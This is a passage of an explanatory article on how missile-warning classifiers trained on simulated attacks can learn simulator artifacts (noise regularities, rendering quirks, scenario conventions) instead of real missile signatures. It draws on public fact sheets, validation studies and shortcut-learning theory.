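# Missile detection models that learn simulator artifacts instead of real missile signatures

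## Why missile detection models are trained on simulated attacks

A missile detection model is a program that reports whether sensor data show a missile. Developers build it with machine learning, using a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the correct answers for many examples. Almost no real examples of nuclear missile attacks exist, so developers use a simulator to compute what a sensor would record during one.

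Simulated data also contains simulator artifacts, which are patterns produced by the simulator rather than by the missile. For example, the noise may be more regular than a real sensor's, or the attacks may always begin at the same point in the file. A model can score almost perfectly on simulated attacks by recognizing these artifacts, and then fail to report a real missile because the real sensor data lacks them.

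### How missile warning works

Hot rocket exhaust gives off infrared light that a satellite can detect from high orbit. The United States watches for it with the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS). According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS)* fact sheet, the payload has a scanner that sweeps the Earth continuously and a "step-starer" that points at chosen areas and returns to them quickly. The satellite processes the signal on board and transmits the events it detects, along with the raw scene, so computers on the ground can analyze everything the sensor recorded. The constellation images the Earth's entire surface every 10 seconds, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a profile from the Washington think tank CSIS.

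Sensors can detect a missile's exhaust only while its engine burns. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, estimate that powered flight often ends as little as a minute after detection, and probably no more than 250 seconds after it even for slow-burning intercontinental missiles. At one image every 10 seconds, that allows roughly six to 25 images, plus any from the staring sensor. The rise and fall of brightness across those images is part of the missile's signature, the pattern it produces in a sensor.

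Anything in the scene other than the missile that produces a sensor response, such as sunlit cloud, is clutter. Around 1960, when the Air Force was developing its MIDAS infrared warning satellites, some people feared that background radiance and cloud clutter would prevent an effective system (George Washington University, 2013). Satellites were attractive because they promised earlier warning. After an early MIDAS failure, Time magazine reported that they should give nearly 30 minutes' warning of a Russian long-range missile, compared with 15 from the best radars.

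Radar detects the missile later, once it has climbed above the radar's horizon. A radar transmits radio pulses and measures their echoes, so it can detect the body of the missile whether or not the engine is burning. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Upgraded Early Warning Radars* fact sheet, the system must tell vehicle types apart, calculate launch and impact points, and track enough objects at once to recognize a massive attack. The crew makes the final check on whether a warning is valid. CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* explains that trade-offs between frequency and power can restrict a radar to either tracking objects or telling them apart.

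Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that an alert in the United States requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems. Specialists call the combination of infrared and radar "dual phenomenology". It is useful because the two sensors make different errors. Sunlight on a cloud can look like exhaust to an infrared sensor but doesn't produce a missile-like radar track, so radar should not confirm a false satellite alarm like the Soviet one of 1983.

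That protection could weaken if the data from each sensor went to a trained model. Two models trained on the same simulated attacks might make the same mistake, even if the physical sensors have no error in common.

### What a trained classifier would do

A 2011 U.S. Strategic Command instruction, released under the Freedom of Information Act, divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) quotes the definitions. Detection means distinguishing an event such as a launch from known satellites and from noise like aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means separating events that threaten American interests from those that do not, using features such as location and direction of flight. Notification means passing the result to command centers.

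The instruction also treats anomalous reports as something operators can reduce but never eliminate, because the rate of such reports rises and falls with the ability to detect. Engineers describe this tradeoff with two rates. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system reports. The false alarm rate is the share of target-free cases that it reports as targets, or the number of such reports per unit of time or area. Hayes notes that commanders facing short-range missiles accept more false reports in exchange for speed, while the strategic system has little room for error.

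A trained classifier in this chain could pick the launch out of the infrared scene, identify the missile's type, and estimate how many missiles were launched, from where, and toward what. Identifying the type matters because the instruction lists mistyping among the reporting errors that prompt wrong actions further up the chain. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggest using AI to compare a new infrared signature with those of earlier launches from the same place, and to merge satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can. They add that governments are often not open about how much of this they already do.

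Older methods rely on rules that people write. The simplest rule is a threshold. Saltini and colleagues describe a system that automatically generates alerts when processed data exceed a preset limit, as with a significant heat signature. The patent *Missile surveillance method and apparatus* describes a more elaborate method that uses templates of brightness across several infrared bands, one for the missile and one for the background. A processor measures how well the incoming spectrum matches each template. Templates are known to be brittle, because a flight no longer fits if the motor burns longer than planned or the attacker chooses a higher trajectory.

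Machine learning is still a way of programming computers, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) puts it, but the instructions come from data. An engineer can read a threshold and know which property of the missile it uses. Hruby and Miller point out that one can determine a neural network's parameters and still be unable to establish the reason for them.

Hand-made methods also depend on simulation. Silberman's *Parametric Classification Techniques for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* starts from the need to model how the lethal object and the objects around it will appear to the sensor. A poor model of the missile hurts both hand-made methods and neural networks. A network has a further weakness because it can use any regularity in its examples, including ones no engineer knew were there.

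### Why real examples are scarce

Missile launches are frequent enough to provide plenty of real recordings of burning rockets. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, which operates the warning satellites, and says that hundreds may fly in a day during a war. But nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, in which many long-range missiles would rise together, perhaps accompanied by decoys, and some would be of types their owner has seldom flown.

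Tests fill only part of this gap. A test usually involves one missile launched on a planned date from a known range, which is very different from a salvo. Hruby and Miller also describe tests to obtain data as limited and expensive. For newer or less tested missiles, they expect developers to supplement real launch signatures with physical models of rocket combustion. Little real data exists for hypersonic missiles, which maneuver at very high speed. Hruby and Miller think developers will have to use simulated flights instead, but warn that these cannot replace large amounts of real data.

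Militaries put effort into collecting measured data, meaning data that a physical sensor has recorded. Satellite Today's *Satellite Gathers Information In Tracking Missile Launch* (2007) reported that a launch exercise that year gave the American NFIRE satellite the chance to photograph a boosting rocket at high and low resolution. Program officials wanted the images partly to learn to tell the exhaust plume from the rocket body. Engineers also measure stand-ins for missiles. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Expands Missile Signature Characterization Capabilities* describes a burner, designed to be towed behind an aircraft, that imitates the plumes of missiles of different sizes and propellants by burning liquids that ignite on contact with air. The burner's data are measured but don't come from a missile, and a model could presumably learn the burner's peculiarities much as it learns a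 simulator's.

Secrecy also limits data sharing. Hruby and Miller observe that defense developers need training data from specialized and perhaps classified environments, so they cannot pool large datasets as open researchers do. Sometimes the simulator is closed as well. *PoKER* (2026), which trains a model to estimate the kill probability of an air-to-air missile, restricts access to its missile model on grounds of confidentiality and sovereignty, so outsiders cannot search that simulator for artifacts.

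### Three ways to build a training set

A developer with too little data from real attacks can simulate everything, add simulated missiles to real recordings, or combine simulated attacks with real peacetime data. Each choice can create a label-source confound, in which a model can infer an example's label from where the example came from.

Researchers often simulate all of their data. In *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Thrust Termination Debris and Missile Segments*, Resch trained a neural network to distinguish the reentry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead, from other missile parts and debris above the atmosphere. The network used changes in each object's infrared signature over several seconds. Resch trained and tested it on simulated signatures, across 90 randomly selected scenarios, and it identified the reentry vehicle in 97% of cases. More recently, *Advanced Prediction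 of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) also used simulated flight paths to build a predictor for a related task.

Confounds can arise even when all the examples are simulated. A simulator is often several programs, and if one computes the attack scenes and stores brightness to three decimal places, while another computes the quiet scenes and stores two, the third decimal place marks every attack. Scenario writers can also introduce a cue through what may be called a scenario convention. For example, if every simulated attack comes from the same four launch sites, the model can learn the sites.

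Injection means adding a simulated target to a real sensor recording, which has the advantage that the clouds, glare and sensor noise are all genuine. However, to place a moving plume in the recording, the software may shift and resample the image, which smooths the noise slightly. If the developer leaves the recordings without missiles unedited, a model can learn to associate smoother noise with missiles. It could then miss a real missile, because the noise in an unedited recording would not be smoothed.

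The confound is hardest to avoid when every attack is simulated and every quiet example is real. For example, a dead detector element in a sensor can leave a dark spot in every real image. If the simulator doesn't reproduce the spot, a model can learn to classify any image that has it as quiet. The model could then miss a real attack, because the spot would still be there. In peacetime, the model would look excellent because it would never raise a false alarm.

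Published research unrelated to missiles has also used real data for one class and simulated data for the other. *Integrating Statistical and Machine Learning Approaches to Identify Receptive Field Structure* (2022) trained networks to recognize neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The real recordings held no examples of neurons without that property, so the researchers simulated them. Their test set had 50 real neurons in one class and 50 simulated neurons in the other. A network that only told real from simulated would have scored 100%. Accuracy on that test cannot rule out that the network did this, though nothing here proves that it did.

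### Shortcuts and held-out tests

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of failure shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. A shortcut relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training and test data but not in the conditions of use.

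Their toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout very well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned position. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. This is a partial label-source confound, since the hospital only made the diagnosis more or less likely.

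Developers usually check a model with a held-out test, scoring it on examples they kept out of training. This catches a model that has merely memorized its training examples. But because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, the test does not catch a model that relies on a shortcut.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 simulated scenes, half of them attacks, and the extra decimal place appears in every attack scene and in no quiet one. The developer sets aside 2,000 scenes at random for testing. A model that uses only the decimal place will classify all 2,000 correctly, and so will a model that has learned the exhaust signature perfectly. Testing on more scenes from the same two programs will not distinguish the models. A real sensor stores every scene in one format, so in service the first model would report an attack either always or never.

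Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about the stars and moons, which a model can also separate by counting white pixels. Testing can show which rule the model uses only if the test data differ systematically from the training data. They interpret the "reality gap" in robotics, where a machine trained in simulation does worse in the real world, as a case of shortcut learning from specific details of the simulation. They report that more variety in the simulated colors, textures and lighting helps a lot.

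A model trained on data that contains an artifact doesn't necessarily rely on it. That depends largely on whether the artifact or the real signature is easier to learn. A high score on simulated data doesn't show which one the model learned, and neither do some checks that look stronger. *GURU* (2026) describes a satellite maneuver classifier that was trained entirely on simulated data, because labeled real events are scarce, and scored between 0.95 and 1.00 for every class. As evidence that the data representation captures maneuvers rather than synthetic artifacts, the paper presents a map of its 200,396 simulated records in which similar records lie close together. The three maneuver classes separate cleanly, and low and high orbits appear in every region, which is evidence against orbit height being the hidden cue. But because every record on the map is simulated, an artifact that differed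 between classes would separate them just as cleanly.

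## What simulators add and leave out: evidence from the simulators themselves

Public theses, product pages and validation papers describe the steps simulators use to turn a missile launch into a series of images. Each step can leave patterns that a classifier could learn.

Two American programs cover most of the steps. Photon Research Associates' *Strategic Scene Generation Model (SSGM)* describes the first, which produces image sequences of cloud and terrain with missiles embedded in them. The other, the Air Force Institute of Technology's ASSET, imitates the output of infrared and visible-light sensors. The institute's *AFIT Sensor and Scene Emulation Tool* page lists the Space and Missile Systems Center among ASSET's sponsors. Only US agencies and their contractors can obtain ASSET, but students have described it in public theses.

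### One launch, from exhaust to image

The simulation starts with a flow-field program, which computes the temperature, pressure and composition of the gas throughout the exhaust plume. A second program then computes how much infrared light the gas and its particles emit at each wavelength. *Infrared signature modelling of a rocket jet plume* (Rialland, Guy and colleagues, 2016) describes a chain of this kind at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. Engineers can measure a motor's plume on a test stand, but the plume changes with the missile's speed and altitude. Rialland, Langlois and colleagues (2022) write in *Static versus Dynamic Plume Infrared Signature Measurements and Simulations* that estimating those changes requires simulation. To check their simulation, they fired a motor inside a supersonic air stream that imitated flight at Mach 2.

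A full plume calculation for every instant of a flight would be slow, so a simulator may compute the plume at selected points and interpolate between them. The brightness curves for all simulated flights of one missile type could then have the same smooth segments and corners. The SSGM also uses one set of plume codes below 50 kilometers and another above. Unless the two sets agree exactly at that altitude, the brightness will jump or bend there in every simulated launch, and a classifier could learn to detect this change.

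Simplified physics has a similar effect. *Aircraft engine exhaust plume phenomenology modeling improvements*, from the US defense information center DSIAC, reports that developers modeled the F-16C's exhaust with a reduced version of a missile plume code because computing power was limited. The approach suited the B-52's engines over a limited range of flight conditions but had limitations for other aircraft.

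The atmosphere absorbs some of the plume's light and adds light of its own. Programs such as the standard code MODTRAN calculate both effects. *A Focal Plane Array and Electronics Model for CMOS and CCD Sensors* (Fernandez, 2019) compares ASSET's four atmosphere settings, which range from ignoring the atmosphere to calculating its effect at every point in the scene. A faster setting scales the values instead. Its images resemble those of the full calculation, except that they exaggerate the atmosphere's effect toward the edges. If only the attack scenes used the faster setting, that exaggeration would distinguish them from the other scenes.

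Simulators usually take the background from a stored image. ASSET can rescale the image's brightness or reflectivity to a chosen range, while the SSGM computes clouds and terrain separately and overlays the plume on them. A classifier could memorize a background that appears mainly in attack scenes. A real plume low in the atmosphere can light up the cloud around it, but an overlay leaves the background unchanged.

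The simulator then blurs the scene as the sensor's lenses and mirrors would. The blur spreads a distant missile's point of light over several pixels, in a pattern that depends on where the point falls within its pixel. A simulator that always places the target at the center of a pixel produces the same symmetrical spot every time, which a real missile would rarely do. ASSET avoids this artifact because its object files give positions in fractions of a pixel. *Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks* (Sinn, 2019) reproduces these files, which include positions such as column 26.12 and row 11.83.

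Finally, the simulator models the detector. ASSET multiplies the rate of arriving photons by the exposure time and by the share of photons that release an electron. It adds stray current and noise, converts the electrons to counts, and rounds down to a whole number. If the noise comes from a random number generator that treats every pixel alike, the frame lacks the patterns that a real sensor's electronics would leave.

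### Simulated radar echoes

Radar simulation often starts from a computer-aided design (CAD) model of the object's shape. A typical program divides the surface into small facets, calculates how each one reflects a radio wave at a given frequency and angle, and adds the reflections together, accounting for their phases. It produces a radar image by repeating this over many frequencies, to separate parts of the object by distance, and over many angles, to separate them sideways.

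Real missiles of the same type differ slightly in their dimensions, surface finish and fittings, but every echo computed from one CAD model comes from the same object, with perfectly flat panels and sharp edges. A model of the missile's body alone also omits any echo from the exhaust. While a solid-fuel motor burns, its exhaust can reflect radio waves because it contains free electrons.

Viewing geometry adds another regularity. *Persistent feature reconstruction of resident space objects* (2025) uses simulated radar images of a spacecraft, with a bandwidth of 5 GHz, a range resolution of 3 centimeters and about 126 frames in an average pass. In the modeled pass, the solar panels lie parallel to the plane of the Earth's equator because that is a convenient reference, although a real spacecraft would turn them toward the sun. A classifier trained only on such passes could learn that angle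 as part of the spacecraft's appearance. Researchers have measured how much such differences reduce performance using paired synthetic and measured radar images of vehicles.

### Rendering regularities

These simulations contain three kinds of artifacts: rendering regularities, idealized noise and scenario conventions. Rendering regularities, such as the interpolated brightness curve and the centered target, come from the way software draws the scene. There are more examples in research on small infrared targets, where injection is common.

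*Dense Nested Attention Network for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2021) places synthetic targets on real infrared backgrounds. It sets each target's signal-to-clutter ratio, a measure of how far the target stands out from its surroundings, at a fixed value such as 3, 4, 5 or 6. It then blurs the image with a 5-by-5-pixel Gaussian filter, which averages neighboring pixels and gives nearer ones more weight. The ratios of real targets vary continuously, and no software has blended their edges into the background.

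*Background Semantics Matter* (2024) varies how strongly it blurs the edges of pasted targets, so a model cannot rely on one degree of softness, but the blending always follows a Gaussian formula. The same formula can also distort the labels. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey, criticizes a dataset in which the labeled outlines of Gaussian targets are systematically larger than the true targets. A model trained on those outlines learns the wrong size, and a test that uses the same outlines counts that size as correct.

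Some regularities result from sensible attempts to make a target visible. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (Liiv, Soodla and colleagues, 2026) made drones glow more strongly against darker backgrounds to keep enough contrast, but a real drone's temperature doesn't depend on the background. The paper also produced 20,000 scenes from 1,362 backgrounds, about 15 per background, using different crops to add variety, which is a reasonable way to get more from limited material. If the dataset also contained empty scenes, though, the developer would need to use each background equally often with and without a target.

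### Idealized noise

The simplest noise model adds an independent random number to every pixel, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Fernandez notes that Gaussian noise alone cannot effectively represent some noise sources in real detectors. Some pixels or columns always read high or low, and sensitivity drifts over time. Small movements of the satellite shift the bright edge of a cloud from one pixel to the next, and charged particles in orbit strike the detector and leave sudden bright spots.

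Generated images may have too little noise. Liiv and colleagues used an image generator whose scenes were often too smooth, so they added Gaussian noise, and noise that imitates the random arrival of photons, to some of the images. Because they chose those images at random, a model couldn't use the added noise to tell which images held a target.

The shape of the noise distribution has a large effect on rare errors. For example, a detector with a one-million-pixel sensor might report any pixel more than five standard deviations above the average. Under Gaussian noise, each pixel has a 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ probability of crossing this threshold by chance, which gives about 0.3 false detections per image.

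Now suppose the noise has the same variance but follows a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but produces extreme values more often. Its standard form has a variance of 5/3, so five standard deviations correspond to t = 5 × √(5/3) ≈ 6.45. The probability of exceeding that value is about 6.64 × 10⁻⁴, which gives about 660 false detections per image, more than 2,000 times the earlier 0.3. To get back to 0.3, an engineer would have to raise the threshold to about 25 standard deviations, and the sensor would then miss most targets dimmer than that.

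If the noise is also independent from frame to frame, the engineer can cut the 660 false detections to about 0.4 by requiring the same pixel to cross the original threshold in two consecutive frames. This doesn't filter out false detections from a defective pixel that always reads high.

Idealized noise can therefore cause a shortcut even when attack scenes and quiet scenes contain exactly the same noise. In the simulated data, the rule that an isolated bright pixel is a target is almost always right. But particle hits and defective pixels also produce isolated bright pixels on a real sensor, so a model that learned this rule would probably raise many false alarms.

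Developers cannot always fix this by recording the sensor's noise in orbit. According to an award listing on Inknowvation, when small computers on board a satellite must select which data to send down, the algorithms have to be trained and installed before the satellite launches and the sensor collects any real-world data. Laboratory recordings can supply some of the detector's fixed patterns, but not the clutter it will see in orbit. Another Inknowvation listing, which proposes using ASSET to develop missile-tracking algorithms, describes complex backgrounds in low orbit that are harder to separate from threats because the satellite is moving.

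### Scenario conventions

Besides the launch sites, whoever designs a simulated attack chooses the time of day, the trajectories and the number of missiles. Suppose every simulated attack has at least 20 missiles and every harmless scene has at most one. A model could then separate them perfectly by counting missiles, but it could miss a real attack with three.

Sinn's thesis lists such choices openly, which shows how they accumulate. Sinn tested whether neural networks trained on ASSET data could locate moving objects too small to show any shape. The initial experiment used one background image, with clouds set so that they did not affect detection. Each scene had one object, moving at a constant speed of about 1.21 pixels per frame along a straight or slightly curved path. Sinn generated 6,000 scenes but kept only the 2,786 in which the object stayed in view for all 16 frames.

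The network located the object in held-out scenes with a median error of 0.31 pixels (horizontal plus vertical). Always guessing the center of the image would have given an error of 9.95 pixels. This is good evidence that the network learned to find these objects, but it could have relied partly on the fact that they always move at 1.21 pixels per frame and never leave the image, whereas a boosting missile accelerates.

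Sinn then relaxed several of these conventions. Scenes could contain several objects or none, and the backgrounds were random crops, though still from one original image. Objects could accelerate, but only at a constant rate. When objects were 20 times as strong as the noise, one network scored 0.9 on validation scenes, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely predictions overlap with the true positions. When Sinn halved the strength and trained the same type of network again, it scored only 0.16. The task can therefore look solved or barely possible depending on the signal strength a scenario author picks.

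Real flights are less regular than simulated ones. The Missile Defense Agency's *Propulsion-Related Signature Modeling* (2012) product sheet lists staging, thrust termination, burnout and maneuvering among real propulsion events. If the second stage in a simulated scenario always ignites after the same delay, a model could learn that delay instead of the signature of staging.

Simulated harmless events matter as much as simulated attacks. If the scenes without an attack contain only cloud and terrain, the model never has to tell an attack from a satellite launch, a gas flare or an explosion, and it can get every answer right just by detecting that something hot appeared. The same issue arises with missile detectors for aircraft. *Simulated Solar Blind UV signatures of missile* trains a detector on simulated combat scenes in ultraviolet light, so what the detector learns about harmless sources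 depends on which ones those scenes include.

### What validation studies compare

Developers check their simulators against measured data. For exhaust plumes, they mostly compare brightness and spectra, which show how brightness varies with wavelength. Rialland and colleagues (2016) compared a computed plume with infrared measurements of a Black Brant research rocket that flew from White Sands in 1997. In *Evaluation of computation codes for rocket plume's infrared signature* (2006), Boischot, Roblin and colleagues measured the particles in a small motor's exhaust, used those measurements as input to the flow calculation, and evaluated the codes against infrared spectra and images.

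These comparisons often find good agreement apart from a localized error. Bobba's *Measurements and predictions of vacuum core infrared radiation* reports excellent agreement for a small solid-fuel motor between 1 and 5.5 micrometers, except between 1 and 2.25 micrometers, where light from hot aluminum oxide particles dominates. Pearce's *Dynamic end-to-end model tested for IR detection algorithms* reports that predictions near the nozzle matched a propellant with 2% aluminum but were too bright for one with the usual 15%. The suggested cause was that CHARM, the code the SSGM uses above 50 kilometers, makes the particles too hot. An engineer calculating total brightness might accept either error, but a classifier that compares two wavelength bands would find the same wrong ratio in every simulated missile that shares the error.

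Scene generators have a longer record of validation. The Rochester Institute of Technology has published a history of this work on DIRSIG, its program for simulating aerial and satellite images. In an early experiment, researchers photographed a parking lot in infrared every hour for 24 hours, recorded the temperatures of 12 objects, and compared both with the simulation. A 1996 study compared the order of brightness of materials in real and simulated images and found average correlations above 0.90. That result is weak evidence about texture or noise, since two images can rank grass, asphalt and roofing identically while differing in fine detail. *The Characterization of a DIRSIG Simulation Environment* also compares measured and simulated brightness, for a desert dune field.

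Fernandez's own validation shows most clearly that a simulator can match a real sensor's mean and standard deviation without reproducing its fixed-pattern noise. He blocked light from the sensor of a high-speed laboratory camera and compared its output with two versions of the ASSET detector model. The real frame had a mean of 547.1 counts and a standard deviation of 151. The older model gave 547.5 and 154, and the improved one gave 547.6 and 155. The older model was marginally closer on both measures, but it scattered the fixed pattern randomly across the pixels, whereas the camera's pattern repeated every 32 columns, presumably because of differences among the circuits that digitize the signal. Fernandez improved the model by tying the pattern to the sensor's architecture.

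A network could detect a pattern that barely changes the standard deviation. Suppose each pixel has random noise of 10 counts, and a real sensor also shifts each column up or down by a fixed 1 count. The overall standard deviation rises only from 10 to about 10.05 counts, which few validation studies would treat as a failure. But averaging 1,000 pixels down a column reduces the random noise to about 0.3 counts, so the 1-count shifts become obvious. Neural networks for images routinely combine many pixels in this way.

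### The case that modern simulators are good enough

Simulators have improved, and developers can correct the errors they find. The Missile Defense Agency upgrades its plume models using data from laboratory experiments and flight tests. *Physics Driven Image Simulation from Commercial Satellite Imagery* (2025) describes a way to build DIRSIG scenes of real places from satellite images with less manual work, and shows a simulated view of a San Diego campus that closely matches a real satellite image. However, visual similarity is weak evidence that a simulator accurately reproduces noise of a few counts.

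Better evidence comes from running the same algorithm on real and simulated images. Two DIRSIG studies did this in 2004, for scenes with buried landmines and with concealed targets. The second found good agreement between real and simulated images in the performance of two algorithms. One flags pixels unlike their surroundings, and the other assigns each pixel to its most probable material. This kind of test is closer to what a missile warning developer needs, because it checks how algorithms perform on the data as well as how the data looks. However, both algorithms rely on averages and on how wavelength bands vary together. They would perform similarly on real and simulated images that matched in those respects, even if a neural network could tell the images apart.

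Simulated data can also improve a neural network's performance. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) combines real infrared images of vehicles with synthetic ones from a game engine. It reports that the synthetic images improved detection of vehicles at angles missing from the training data by 4.6%, to a score of 94.6%. The researchers then mapped which pixels had influenced the network and used the maps to decide how to edit the synthetic vehicles. The edits raised the score to 96.1%. Some made parts of the vehicles more realistic, and others made parts less realistic.

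## Why a classifier prefers the artifact: evidence from theory

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its errors on the training examples. Using an artifact that accompanies the label reduces those errors, just as using a missile's signature does. How much the classifier relies on each depends on how well it predicts the label in the training data and how easily the network can learn it.

Let *y* be the label, +1 for a missile and −1 for no missile. Let *s* measure the signature, such as how closely a brightness curve matches that of a burning engine, and let *a* measure an artifact, such as how smooth the noise is. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines a core feature as one whose distribution for each label is the same in training and in use, and a spurious feature as one whose distribution for each label changes.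 If the simulator models the exhaust correctly, *s* is a core feature and *a* is a spurious one.

Training error depends only on how often each combination of s, a and y occurs in the training data, and those frequencies do not show what caused a value. If a developer swapped the names s and a, training would return the same classifier with the names swapped.

### A worked example

Suppose every missile in the training set is simulated, all the background is real, and the two groups are equally large. The signature s is normally distributed with mean +1 for missiles and −1 for background. The artifact a has mean +3 for missiles and −3 for background. Within each group, s and a are independent and each has a variance of 1.

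The classifier that makes the fewest errors on data from this source compares how probable the measurements are under the missile label and under the other label. For s, the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is ((s + 1)² − (s − 1)²)/2 = 2s. For a, it is ((a + 3)² − (a − 3)²)/2 = 6a. Because s and a are independent given the label, the logarithms add up to 2(s + 3a), so the classifier reports a missile whenever s + 3a is above zero.

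For a simulated missile, the score s + 3a has a mean of 1 + 9 = 10 and a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, so its standard deviation is about 3.16. It falls below zero with a probability of about 0.08%. Background scores have the mirror-image distribution around zero, so the error rate in the held-out test is also about 0.08%. A detector that used s alone would have an error rate of 16%, about 200 times higher, so a developer comparing the two would choose the detector that uses s + 3a.

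The sensor that recorded the real background also records real missiles, so a is near −3 for them. Their mean score is 1 − 9 = −8, and the detector reports about 0.6% of real missiles. The detector that uses s alone still reports 84%.

In peacetime, a system that classified one scene every 10 seconds would process 8,640 a day. The detector using s + 3a would raise about seven false alarms a day and the one using s alone about 1,370, so operators would have good reason to keep the first. Lowering the first detector's threshold would not make it useful against real missiles. To report 84% of them, it would also have to report 64% of real background scenes, because the artifact's random variation obscures the signature.

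Reversing the confound produces false alarms instead. Suppose the missile examples are recordings of real test launches and the quiet scenes are simulated. Then *a* is near +3 for everything a real sensor records, and the detector reports 99.4% of real background scenes as missiles. Operators would notice this within minutes. If real data resemble neither training group and *a* is near zero, the result falls between the two cases.

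| Detector | Mean of a in real data | Real missiles reported | Real background reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| s + 3a | −3 | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| s + 3a | 0 | 62% | 38% |
| s + 3a | +3 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| s alone | any | 84% | 16% |

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that an ordinary classifier's test accuracy falls as a spurious cue becomes more closely tied to the label in training. Shape determined the label, and color agreed with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p increased from 0.5 to 0.98, the classifier's training accuracy rose toward 99%, while its test accuracy fell to 14%. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

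### Simplicity bias

In the worked example, the artifact predicts the label better than the signature does. Neural networks can also rely on an artifact that predicts the label less well than the signature if the artifact is simpler to use, a tendency called simplicity bias.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A rule such as "the noise is smoother than this value" needs one threshold, so it is simpler than a rule such as "the ratio of brightness in two infrared bands lies between these values", which needs two.

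Their theorem covers data with a one-threshold feature and a two-threshold feature, each of which predicts the label perfectly, plus many inputs of pure noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. It starts from small random weights and trains on a large sample by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. With high probability, the trained network makes almost no test errors and relies almost entirely on the one-threshold feature. Its weight on that feature exceeds its weight on the two-threshold feature by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs.

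Shah and colleagues then tested larger networks on images with a handwritten digit stacked above a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard architectures reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photographs with random ones had no effect on the networks' outputs, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks could have used the photographs, since one of the same architectures scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

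The most worrying result for missile detection is that networks relied on a simple feature alone even when complex features were more accurate. The simple feature could classify 95% of examples correctly, while each complex feature could classify all of them. The networks still misclassified about 5% of examples, even after Shah and colleagues searched over training settings and selected the best networks by validation accuracy. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, also ignored the complex features. This supports the concern that models trained on the same simulated attacks would share mistakes.

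Later work gives this result a firmer basis. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial datasets in which features are easy to define. They give a general definition of simplicity bias and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, find that networks have a built-in preference for simple functions. The probability of a function falls roughly as 2^−K, where K is its complexity in bits, so a rule that takes 10 more bits to describe starts out about 1,000 times less probable. They could measure this directly only in a small model system, and argue from similar behavior that it holds for larger networks.

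*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes the whole course of training. In its data, the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input is informative alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a small share λ of examples. The network's response to the shortcut grows exponentially and soon determines almost every prediction. The shortcut then suppresses learning of the real signal, even with enough data for the network to learn that signal if the shortcut were absent. By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it doesn't. The proof requires λ to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. A pure label-source confound is the extreme case, λ = 0, because no training example contradicts the artifact.

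Other recent work limits how far these results generalize:

- *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the stacked images and examines the strongest components of trained networks. It finds that networks do generally pay attention to the photographs, which suggests that some information about the complex feature may survive in a network whose output ignores it.
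- *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two training algorithms on digit images with an artificial pixel cue. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, did better than Muon, a newer algorithm with less simplicity bias. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better.
- Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, build on findings that trace the bias to ReLU units. They conclude that it is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks.

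Simplicity bias therefore helps a missile detector when the real signature is simpler or more prominent than the artifact, which depends on the artifact. A missing dark spot is very simple, but a slight regularity in how brightness changes over 20 images may be harder to learn than the flash of the engine.

### Gradient starvation

A second line of theory explains why a network can stop learning the signature once it has learned the artifact. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for the tendency of frequent features to slow the learning of rarer ones.

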